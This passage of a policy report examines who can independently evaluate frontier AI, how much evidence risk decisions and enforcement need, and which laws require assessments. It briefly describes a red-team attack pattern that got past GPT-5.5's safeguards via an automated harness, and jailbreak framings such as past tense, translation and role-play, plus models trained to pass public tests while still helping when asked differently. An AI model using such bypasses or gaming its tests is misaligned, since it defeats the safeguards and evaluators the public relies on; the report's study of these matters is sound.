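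Tests of safeguards also depend on skill. Experts at the UK institute found a single attack pattern that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that reapplied the attack at every step of a task. A team that typed a few hundred prompts by hand might have reported that the safeguards worked.

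OpenAI has an obvious interest in how outsiders test its models. It asks them to run at least one baseline through Codex, a sensible minimum because real users have Codex too. But evaluators who rely on a company's tools and guidance may miss the same problems the company does. The playbook leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, where the methods are least developed and independent ideas would help most.

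### Who has the people and the computing power

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone who understands each job on the development team, because otherwise it can't audit that part of the work. This standard is too strict for some tasks, since an auditor can check whether a filter was on without knowing how to train a model. It is much closer to the truth for tests of dangerous abilities, and by it only the AI companies have complete teams.

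Two research papers help to compare the rest. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, rates different kinds of auditor on independence, resources, competence and access. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues from the University of Oxford and several other organisations, examines who can create the tests. The table combines both papers' points with the cases in earlier sections.

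| Assessor | Staff and pay | Computing power | Specialist knowledge | Classified information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | The people who built the model, on the highest pay | Its own | Strongest on the model itself | Hard to use on a large scale |
| Private evaluator | Small, flexible teams | Fees, grants or free credits | Often deep in one field | Hard to use on a large scale |
| University | Researchers with other duties, on academic pay | Grants and short-term credits | Wide range of subjects | Only for people with clearance |
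| Government institute | Slower to hire, on public pay | Public budget | Can call on the state's weapons experts | Available to cleared staff |

Governments' advantage is clearest in classified work. Some private staff can get security clearances, but Thurnherr and colleagues write that the private sector cannot use the most sensitive material in some areas of national security. They warn against exaggerating the need for classified information. Much biological risk assessment involves testing whether a model gives useful help with laboratory methods, which a biologist without a clearance can judge.

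The shortage of skilled people affects every assessor outside the companies. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, says that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions an audit raises. A bill in Massachusetts would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months and compliance audits every year. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, called ongoing auditing "a really intensive ask", though she did not think the difficulty was insurmountable.

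A rough calculation shows the scale. METR's autumn assessment of a single question at Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's work. If five companies each needed three evaluations a year on three kinds of risk, and each took as long, the total would be:

5 × 3 × 3 × 27 = 1,215 weeks of work, or about 27 people working 45 weeks a year

But METR mostly analysed data that Anthropic already had. An assessor who had to build and run new tests would need more people. Stein and colleagues assume that some audits could take up to a dozen auditors for a single threat. A standing team of twelve for each of three threats at five companies would take 180 people.

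Stein and colleagues reach a similar order of magnitude with a different method. They scaled the staffing of US regulators in other high-risk industries to the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024, about $25 billion, and concluded that a public body might need hundreds of auditing staff. They call this a first, simplistic estimate, and the industry has grown a lot since 2024. The mix of staff also matters. Technical specialists make up more than 70% of the auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex products itself.

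The US government's own centre is much smaller. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as "tiny", without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported its director's resignation in July, after three months in the job. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was planning to move three more senior officials to the White House.

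The centre formally belongs to the Commerce Department and is independent within it, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A government assessor doesn't need an AI company's money, but it can still come under political pressure. Since the centre has stopped publishing, outsiders cannot judge the quality of its current work.

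Some people in Washington want to reverse the decline. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In October, Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) called for the government to start rebuilding its expertise immediately.

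The centre can draw on outside expertise. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test by the AI data company Scale that is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. A small institute can get more done this way, but it still needs enough chemists of its own to judge whether the test is good.

The UK institute shows that a government can acquire the necessary skill. It found the attack on GPT-5.5 and also developed Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations. METR, one of the most experienced private evaluators, has switched to Inspect for its own measurements.

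### Which work governments should do themselves

To decide which audits a government should run, Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes, mostly in the US. They included aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants and the accounts of listed companies. Public bodies did more of the work themselves where the risks were severe or uncertain, where claims were expensive to verify and where the information was sensitive. The paper turns this pattern into three steps:

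1. Decide whether the audit is critical, using those same features. If it is, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work.
2. Ask who has, or could efficiently build, the resources, competence and access. A large number of audits that don't involve secrets favours private firms.
3. Choose the kind of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

For frontier AI, they conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in critical-risk tests that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could handle governance audits, most security audits and standardised tests that use only inputs and outputs.

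This method shows who audits in other industries but not how well they do it, a limitation that Stein and colleagues acknowledge. An arrangement can be common and still work badly, as Gujarat's pollution audits showed.

Thurnherr and colleagues ask who should develop a test in the first place. Whoever writes a test decides which abilities count as dangerous, so a company that writes its own could make it too easy even if somebody else runs it. The memo considers four arrangements: a government institute develops the test alone, works with contractors, or funds outsiders to develop it, or the AI company does it. (AI companies could fund outsiders as well.)

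The memo's abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing who develops a test, but its text lists eight. Four concern the risk: how much expertise is needed to understand it, how secret the information is, how urgent the test is, and whether the developer has good incentives to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, how much technical skill it takes, and how easily somebody else could verify that the test works. A government first uses the criteria to identify who can develop the test, then looks among them for someone who is fast and who is independent enough given how serious the risk is.

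These criteria can conflict. For an urgent new risk, the company can often develop a test fastest because it has the model before anyone else, but it also has the strongest interest in a favorable result. The memo proposes resolving this by asking whether a public body would notice if the company's test didn't work. That is reasonable, but a government can only delegate safely this way if it employs people skilled enough to notice.

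Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a model could give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, and needs access to the model's internals to be sure. Both frameworks assign this test to a government, because the harm could be enormous and the work may involve classified information. But researchers could test a model's help with publicly available knowledge without classified information or deep access, by running a human uplift study, which measures how much the model helps people with a relevant task. The memo suggests that governments pay several outside groups to develop such tests, and possibly require companies to develop some as well.

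A security audit, which checks whether a company protects its model weights, is a more familiar job, and security firms already do similar work in other industries. Stein and colleagues would leave most of these audits to private auditors under public oversight, except where leaked audit information would harm the public. The memo covers only model tests, but its criteria also support using private auditors here, because the skills are common and a second auditor can recheck access logs. Defending weights against a foreign intelligence service is harder, and a government presumably knows more about what such a service can do.

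Applying Stein and colleagues' framework to a bias test of a hiring tool stretches it, because they exclude audits of products. Many employers use such tools, the data are not state secrets, and New York's impact ratio is a standard calculation, all of which favour private auditors. The result is also easy to verify under the memo's criteria, since anyone with the selection records can recompute the ratio. Deciding what to measure is harder. An auditor could calculate every required ratio correctly and still miss that a tool rejects disabled applicants if nobody recorded who was disabled.

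### Skilled people with ties to the companies

Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned how at the companies that build them, or could work there. An evaluator that refuses to hire from these companies avoids the conflicts of interest described earlier but may run worse tests, and worse tests tend to make dangerous models look safe. An assessor who hopes to work at one of these companies also has a reason not to displease it.

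The overlap extends to research on this question. Thurnherr's co-authors include staff of Apollo Research, SecureBio and the UK institute, all of which could benefit from the memo's proposals for public support. These staff are also among the people best placed to know what developing a test involves.

One compromise is to make people wait before assessing a former employer, instead of excluding everyone who has worked in the industry. A former Google engineer could assess Anthropic immediately but would have to wait some years to assess Google. This would keep the engineer's skill available for assessments, though it would not prevent bias against a former competitor.

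The better long-term remedy is to train more people. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest grants and free computing power for academics, accreditation for evaluators, and public bodies that negotiate access for them. Stein and colleagues found that regulators in aviation and healthcare learned through continued access to companies' information, which let them write standard guidelines and eventually leave more of the auditing to private firms. US Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a bill with a similar sequence. Jacobs told Irwin that the government would do some of the work until there are enough private auditors. To do that, the government would need a larger centre than CAISI is now.

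*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, August 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce the risks of AI. Depending on the kind of risk, between 62% and 87% agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective. But the respondents were told to assume that audits were legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator, so their answers don't show whether outside auditors have the skill to assess frontier models.

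Respondents were more cautious in their written comments. Several questioned whether outside firms had the expertise to assess companies' testing, particularly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and some feared that assessments would become "rubber stamps". Several also thought that governments might know too little about AI to be good auditors. Only 8% of the respondents worked in industry, so the survey provides little evidence of how developers saw the problem. The UK institute's work has since partly resolved the doubt about governments, but outside experts are still scarce.

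### Skill without control of the tests

A team can have the skill to design a good test and still depend on others to run it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish control over what an evaluation tests, and how, from control over the computing power, data, funding and model access it uses. In November they published a study of 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes.

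In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute built new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. The published records don't show Kenya or Canada running a model in this or any other exercise, so national wealth cannot fully explain which countries are recorded as running models. The records cannot show whether either country wanted a larger role.

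Among the African projects, teams that controlled the design but not the resources had partial independence at most. Only two projects had high independence: Sunbird AI in Uganda, which paid for its computing power with a grant, and SAfriSenti in South Africa, which used university hardware and some cloud services. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Twelve cases are also too few for a statistical conclusion.

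Some studies needed little computing power. Sunbird's took about 20 hours on advanced chips, and a study of AI for fetal ultrasound, led from Barcelona, ran on one consumer graphics card. But the African hospitals that supplied the ultrasound scans had no part in the design or analysis. They could not do the evaluation themselves because they lacked the necessary combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority.

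This division of labour can also hide errors. In the exercise on agents, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could judge answers in Kiswahili, but the scoring used the lead institutes' tools. Even with a large budget, an assessor that tests only in English, or trusts an automated score in a language nobody on the team speaks, could miss dangerous answers.

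The study does not yet cover private evaluators in rich countries, but its rules suggest how they would fare. It counts free credits as only partial control over computing power, because the provider can withdraw them. By that rule METR, which receives free tokens, would have only partial control, however skilled its staff are. Adan and colleagues recommend renewable access lasting several years, which would let an evaluator repeat a test on the next model without first requesting access again.

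## How much proof risk management and enforcement each require

Even skilled assessors with good access can often only estimate how likely a problem is. A company deciding whether to release a model can delay it even if the probability of disaster is fairly low, because a delay usually does much less harm than a disaster. An authority that wants to fine the company has to show that it probably broke a rule, and the company may dispute every step of the argument.

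### Two decision rules

A risk manager weighs the possible harm against the price of caution:

delay the release if probability of harm × size of harm > cost of delay

An authority compares the probability of a violation with a fixed standard:

act if probability of a violation > standard of proof

The amount of proof an enforcement authority needs does not depend on the size of the harm. An authority may investigate the most dangerous cases first, but it can't treat weak evidence as strong because the alleged violation is frightening.

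Suppose a law forbids companies to release models with a certain dangerous ability, and that, to use invented numbers, about 10% of models like the one in question have it. A test detects the ability in 80% of the models that have it, but raises a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. Releasing a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm and delaying any release would do 5, so the company should delay whenever the probability of danger is above 5%. The authority needs a probability above 50% to enforce the law.

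Out of 100 such models, 10 have the ability, and the test flags 8 of them. It also flags 9 of the 90 that lack the ability. A flagged model therefore has an 8 in 17 chance, or 47%, of having the ability.

| Evidence | Probability that the model is dangerous | Should the company delay? | Can the authority act if the company releases it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 10% | Yes | No |
| One negative result | 2.4% | No | No |
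| One positive result | 47% | Yes | No |
| Two independent positive results | 88% | Yes | Yes |

After one positive result, the company has a very strong reason to wait, but the authority does not have enough evidence to fine it. If the authority fined every company with one positive result, it would punish more innocent companies than guilty ones. Under a stricter standard of 90%, two positive results would not be enough, but a third would raise the probability of guilt to 98%.

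Even before it ran the test, the company should have planned to delay the release, since a 10% chance of a harm of 100 outweighs a cost of 5. The test is useful to the company because a negative result would justify a release.

The company's answer also depends on whose losses it counts. If it counts only its own, and would bear just 10 of the 100 in harm, its threshold rises from 5% to 50%, and it would release the model despite the positive result.

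The 88% holds only if the two tests are independent. If the first test raised a false alarm because its scoring software misclassified harmless answers, running the same test again would probably repeat the mistake, and the probability would stay near 47%. Kaur (2026) similarly warns in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who attacks a model with a hundred prompts, each building on the last reply, has run only one trial. An independent repeat has to start from the beginning, with a different person or random seed.

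Real estimates are much rougher than these. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the risk manager's reasoning to cyberattacks. It separates the harm that would happen anyway from the harm AI adds, then estimates how much each way of releasing a model would reduce the added harm. By its estimates for June 2026, public access to the most advanced models exceeded the proposed limit on harm even with ordinary strong safeguards, and only internal use was clearly below it. Access for vetted customers might be acceptable if independent audits showed that the protections worked. The paper presents these figures as provisional, and although they are good enough to compare release options, it would be hard to base a fine on them.

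### How much a clean result proves

A company that wants to release a model needs negative results, and those prove little when the harm is rare. Kaur calculates how strong they must be from the cost of each kind of mistake:

required ratio = 1 ÷ (relative cost of an unsafe release × prior odds of danger)

The relative cost is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily. The required ratio is the maximum allowed value of the chance that a dangerous model gets a clean result divided by the chance that an acceptable model does. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is as likely to be dangerous as not, the required ratio is 1 in 100.

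Kaur then works out how many prompts that takes, assuming that an acceptable model gives harmful answers half as often as a dangerous one.

| Harm rate of a dangerous model | Clean answers needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts. Tests of that size can support a release when the harm is common, but a company needs other kinds of evidence for rare catastrophes. Kaur also recommends that companies report what a clean result establishes. For instance, after 520 clean answers, a company can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 1 in 174, if the prompts are independent and resemble those the model will face in use.

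Skilled attackers can produce much stronger evidence than fixed prompts. Suppose an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. An acceptable model would then be nine times as likely as a dangerous one to withstand it. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, it would take about 4,400 fixed prompts to provide equally strong evidence. But a campaign that succeeds against nearly every model, safe or not, provides little evidence about any of them. Developers can estimate a campaign's success rate by trying it on a model known to be dangerous, but Kaur finds that almost none report the result.

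A skilled campaign may be the best way to find out whether a model is dangerous, but it is hard to use in enforcement because it depends on the people who ran it, and another team may not be able to repeat it.

### What a finding needs to survive a challenge

A company can act on a virologist's worry immediately, before anyone knows how to measure what the virologist noticed. It can change the test partway through to follow a lead, and it loses little if it finds nothing. An authority can start from the same worry, but to impose a penalty it needs a rule that the company could have known in advance and a finding that others can check.

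*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends setting the standard of evidence before testing, where feasible. Otherwise an assessor can look at the scores and then choose a threshold just above or below them. Kaur proposes that assessors register their plans publicly.

Companies' own policies often leave more room for judgement. Google DeepMind's safety framework counts safeguards as adequate if the evidence suggests they have reduced the added likelihood of severe harm to "an acceptable level". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the policy for lacking a clear commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short. Such a policy could support good decisions by an experienced committee, but it would be a poor basis for a penalty.

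The method also has to be repeatable. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, noted that test results could lead EU authorities to demand safeguards, withdraw a model from the market or impose a fine. They wanted assessors to keep the test data, code, random seeds and a description of the computing environment so that others could reproduce the result. They accepted that some useful evaluations may not be reproducible, but wanted assessors to justify each exception.

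Repeating a test also requires people to agree on what counts as a failure. One measure of agreement between graders is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If two graders disagree about 10% of answers, and chance alone would make them disagree about 40%, alpha is 0.75. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory tests, 0.70 for scoring risks, and 0.80 for tests that decide deployment or legal compliance. An alpha of 0.75 would therefore be enough to warn a company but not to support a fine. Caban applies the 0.80 minimum to every test that decides deployment. That suits a decision to release, but a decision to delay can reasonably rest on weaker evidence, as the example with one positive result shows.

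Many tests cannot be shown to meet any of these levels because nobody measured the agreement between graders. Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. Even high agreement doesn't make a test valid. In one benchmark, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks, and graders could have agreed completely on those scores.

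A company that wants to contest a finding will look for gaps in the record. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 0 to 2 for how thoroughly they reported nine kinds of context. The average score was 0.86, and the lowest scores were for how the assessors were chosen and paid (0.15) and for their access and resources (0.35). The study scored the reporting and not the tests, so some of the tests may have been excellent. But a company can easily contest a finding if the assessor cannot say later which version of the model was tested or whether its safeguards were on.

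The company must also have a chance to answer. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a general-purpose model provider facing a fine receives preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to respond, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can see the documents the findings mention, with confidential passages removed. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine.

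The same regulation allows faster action on weaker evidence. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order temporary measures on a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show a violation. It can even keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. The regulation doesn't quantify this standard, but a single positive test might meet it. An authority can then act somewhat like a risk manager while it gathers the proof it needs for a fine.

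### Why laws often require procedures

It is much easier to prove that a company never filed a report than that its model is too dangerous. An authority can confirm from its own records that a report is missing, without any testing. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, point out that an authority that regulates outcomes has to judge a model from a limited number of tests, while the company knows much more about the model's weaknesses.

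Laws therefore often require companies to test, document and report without specifying what result they must get. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, find this pattern in both the EU and the US. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but specifies little about those methods. This restraint is reasonable because a detailed test written into law could be obsolete within a year, but it leaves companies to decide what an adequate evaluation is.

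Technical standards were supposed to fill part of this gap. According to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, the European bodies writing standards for high-risk AI systems missed their August 2025 deadline, and providers have been defining compliance themselves in the meantime.

Procedural duties also produce evidence that would not otherwise exist. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he argued that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) replies that insisting on evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to gather. If nobody has to test for a harm until somebody has proved it, the proof may come only when the harm occurs. A duty to test and report burdens a company much less than a ban does, so a government can justify it with weaker evidence.

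Such laws lose a direct connection to safety. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) objects that process documentation "makes no falsifiable claim about system behaviour". A company can follow every step and still release a dangerous model, and it can be fined for a late form even if its model is harmless. An authority that checked only whether Anthropic had a policy on bioweapon filters would have missed the gap on its contractor platforms.

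The paper instead proposes that companies certify that their system's failure rate is below a stated limit. An authority can test this claim, but somebody has to choose the limit legitimately, and Kaur's figures suggest that certification would be impractical for very rare failures.

Singh and colleagues propose that companies bet on their own models, so that the authority doesn't have to prove anything. Suppose a rule requires a failure rate below 1%. A company pays a fee of 1 to have its model tested on 300 random cases, and if the model makes no mistakes, the company wins a licence worth 20.

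expected value of the licence = 20 × (1 − failure rate)³⁰⁰

A company whose model fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing. Its expected winnings are 0.98, which is below the fee, so it does better to stay out. With a failure rate of 0.1%, it would have a 74% chance of passing and expected winnings of about 15. Companies therefore enter or stay out based on what they privately know about their models.

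The scheme is harder on a company that only just complies. With a failure rate of 0.9%, it would have about a 7% chance of passing. The bet would make money on average but usually lose, so a cautious company might not enter. The scheme also fails for rules that a company could satisfy by mixing two models that each break them. For example, a company could combine a hiring tool that favours men with one that favours women and get equal selection rates overall. Singh and colleagues prove that a rule can sort companies perfectly only if no such mixture can pass and the rule meets a further technical condition.

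### Published tests and secret tests

Companies should be able to find out what a law requires of them, which is a reason to publish the tests. But developers can train their models to pass public tests. Paskov and colleagues warn that benchmarks also become less reliable as their questions leak into training data.

A model may then learn to refuse the test's wording while still giving dangerous help when asked differently. Kaur cites attacks that got past safeguards by putting a request in the past tense, translating it or presenting it as role-play. If training to the test cut the detection rate in the earlier example from 80% to 20%, a negative result would leave a 9% probability that the model is dangerous, up from 2.4%. That probability is above the company's 5% threshold, so a negative result would no longer justify a release.

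Secret tests are harder to game, but they are also harder to defend, because a company that fails one may not know what it did wrong or whether the test was faulty. If the test changes every year, the company may also fail with a model no more dangerous than one that passed before.

This argument has already arisen over US bank regulation. Every year the Federal Reserve estimates how well large banks would withstand a severe recession, and the results affect how much capital they must hold. Business groups sued the Fed in 2024, claiming that the secrecy of its testing framework violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make rules (Mondaq, *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*). On 30 September 2026 the Fed voted 6–1 to invite public comment each year on its scenarios and models and to average results over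 two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

The banks gained predictability, as the Fed expects yearly swings in the capital requirements to fall by about half. But a bank that knows the models well can favour assets that the models treat leniently. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Michael Barr, the one governor who voted against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and the banks' resilience. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, thought the Fed should stop using such an "increasingly hollow" exercise to set capital requirements. He would use it as a flexible tool to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, which would in effect move the test from enforcement to risk management.

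AI regulators could publish which abilities they test for, how they score answers and what result counts as a failure, but keep the exact questions secret. Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep such questions under controlled access. The European Commission's rules let it require a company to turn off logs that would record the Commission's testing, which would help keep the questions secret. Once a fine becomes likely, the company's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full file under a confidentiality agreement, so they could look for faults in a secret test without passing the questions to the company's developers.

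### How much testing a law can fairly demand

A stricter standard of proof usually means more testing, which takes money, time and access. Under EU law, measures that impose such burdens must be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, examines what this principle means for the tests that the AI Act requires of the most advanced models. Several of the researchers work at the European AI Office, which helps enforce the act, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

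A required test has to meet three conditions:

- **Suitable:** it provides at least a minimum of useful information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive enough to detect changes in the model's ability, specific to the risk, and scientifically rigorous.
- **Necessary:** no other test is at least as informative and less of a burden. Burden includes the cost of developing and running the test, and any intrusion into the company's systems or business.
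- **Balanced:** the burden does not clearly outweigh the information gained. A regulator should consider how dangerous the model seems, how sure anyone is of that, and how easily the company can bear the cost.

Mougan and colleagues apply these conditions to three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. In HonestCyberEval, the model sees code with planted flaws, which makes the task easier and the test cheap. A model that fails this easier task is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, but one that passes may still be unable to attack real software. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and covers more stages of an attack, but it is harder to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and gives the most reliable statistics, but it appears to cost the most.

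None of the three tests replaces the others, because each gives a level of information that the others can't provide at lower cost. A regulator could require the cheapest test first and ask for the others only if the model does well or there are other signs of danger. This makes sense if the model fails because it lacks the ability, not because the testers did too little to elicit it, so Mougan and colleagues want the failure to be convincing and unambiguous before testing stops.

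The earlier example shows how a company could put a value on a test. Without the test, it would delay at a cost of 5. With it, there is a 17% chance of a positive result, which leads to a delay, and an 83% chance of a negative one, which leads to a release with an expected harm of 2.4:

expected loss with the test = 0.17 × 5 + 0.83 × 2.4 ≈ 2.85

The test saves about 2.15, so it is worth running if it costs less than that. Regulators rarely have such numbers. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established how to decide whether two tests are equally informative, or how to weigh information against burden. A company and a regulator can therefore reasonably disagree about whether a test is excessive or essential. EU courts leave regulators some discretion over complex technical questions, and the precautionary principle in EU law favours more testing while the risk remains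 uncertain.

### Who writes the tests

Companies that write their own tests can make them easy to pass. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that these companies also gain political power.

A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) develop standards with manufacturers, users, regulators and other interested groups, following rules for voting and handling objections. In most industries, people agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI the evaluations come first and take the place of the standard. A company publishes a test, others adopt it, and policymakers begin to treat it as if experts and the public had agreed on it.

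A company that writes a test for child safety or election misinformation can present itself as an authority on those subjects, even though its expertise is in AI. Abdu and Jacobs cite OpenAI, which describes itself as "leading the way in safety" and points to its work on children, bias and elections. A seemingly technical choice may also determine whose safety matters or which languages to test.

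Abdu and Jacobs also think companies can use the immaturity of testing to delay regulation. Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy compared with that of cars and aeroplanes, and called for funding to develop it. They read this as an argument for delay that leaves technical experts, many of them in industry, at the centre of policy. But Amodei's description was accurate, and better measurement would make enforcement easier, so companies and regulators could both want the funding.

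With no agreed standard, companies can also choose among tests. Suppose five independent tests each detect a dangerous ability 80% of the time, and a company runs all five but publishes only the most favourable result. A dangerous model has a 67% chance of passing at least one:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Publishing every result would solve that particular problem, but the company would still have chosen which five tests to run.

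Abdu and Jacobs want governments to ensure that standards come before evaluations, and that experts on the relevant harms and representatives of the public help write both. They acknowledge that industry has often had too much influence over ordinary standards too, and that copying the form of a standards body would not remove the conflicts of interest.

Their remedy would also take time, as the missed European deadline shows, and companies will keep releasing models while the committees work. An authority could use companies' tests provisionally, with a fixed date for reviewing them and a requirement to publish all results. It could also settle the political questions first, such as which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable, because answering them doesn't require knowing how to build the test.

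## Laws that make assessments enforceable

By December 2026, the EU, California, New York, Illinois and New York City had laws that require companies to assess AI, publish what they find or hire outsiders to check it, although experts had not agreed on how to test AI. Several of these laws have not taken effect yet, and the most demanding US proposal is still a bill.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Who assesses | Maximum penalty |
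|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Adopted, but main duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | The provider, or an outside body for some systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | The provider, and the European Commission if it chooses | The same |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer | $1 million per violation |
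| New York RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The developer and an outside auditor | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | Outside organisations that companies may hire | None for staying out |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill, sent to House committees in July 2026 | Outside auditors, who need a licence to assess the largest developers | $1 million per violation per day |
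| New York City Local Law 144 | In force, with fines possible since July 2023 | An outside auditor | $1,500 per violation per day |

### Which systems need an outside body in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, counts an AI system as high-risk if it has a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, or is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check, such as many medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which covers risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For most of the sensitive uses, the provider does the whole assessment itself.

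| System | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, and most uses by police, border authorities and courts | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, that fully follow the EU's harmonised standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems that do not fully follow such standards, or for which none exist | An outside body |
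| AI in regulated products | Whoever the law on that product requires, which for riskier medical devices is an outside body |

The outside body is called a notified body. It is usually a private organisation that a national government has approved for the purpose, and the provider pays it. If police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

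The late standards therefore prevent companies that sell face recognition from certifying themselves until there is a standard to follow. But companies that sell hiring tools can certify themselves either way, and without a standard they have more freedom to decide what an adequate assessment looks like.

The EU and New York City have quite different rules for assessing the same hiring tool. The EU's assessment is much broader, but the vendor's own staff can do it. New York City requires an independent auditor, who only has to calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity.

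The public sees little of an EU conformity assessment. The provider signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the system and registers most of the sensitive uses in an EU database. The provider also keeps the technical file for ten years in case a national authority asks for it. That authority can order changes, take the system off the market or impose a fine.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the sensitive uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until 2 December 2027, no provider has to complete a conformity assessment under the act.

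### The Commission's power to test models itself

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, although providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

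Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model when a company's documents do not show whether the company complies, or when the Commission wants to investigate a risk to the whole EU market. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by issuing an alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can also demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, and to its source code.

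Article 101 sets the fines that a company can incur for refusing access. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The risk of a fine is the main difference from the arrangements that METR and the UK AI Security Institute depend on, under which a company can simply refuse.

The implementing regulation that the Commission adopted in 2026 adds the procedure, including the company's right to reply before it is fined. Uuk (2026) commented on the draft for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. Uuk welcomed the legal certainty the regulation would bring but made seven recommendations for improving it, and wanted the procedure to be strong enough to support rigorous, independent evaluations.

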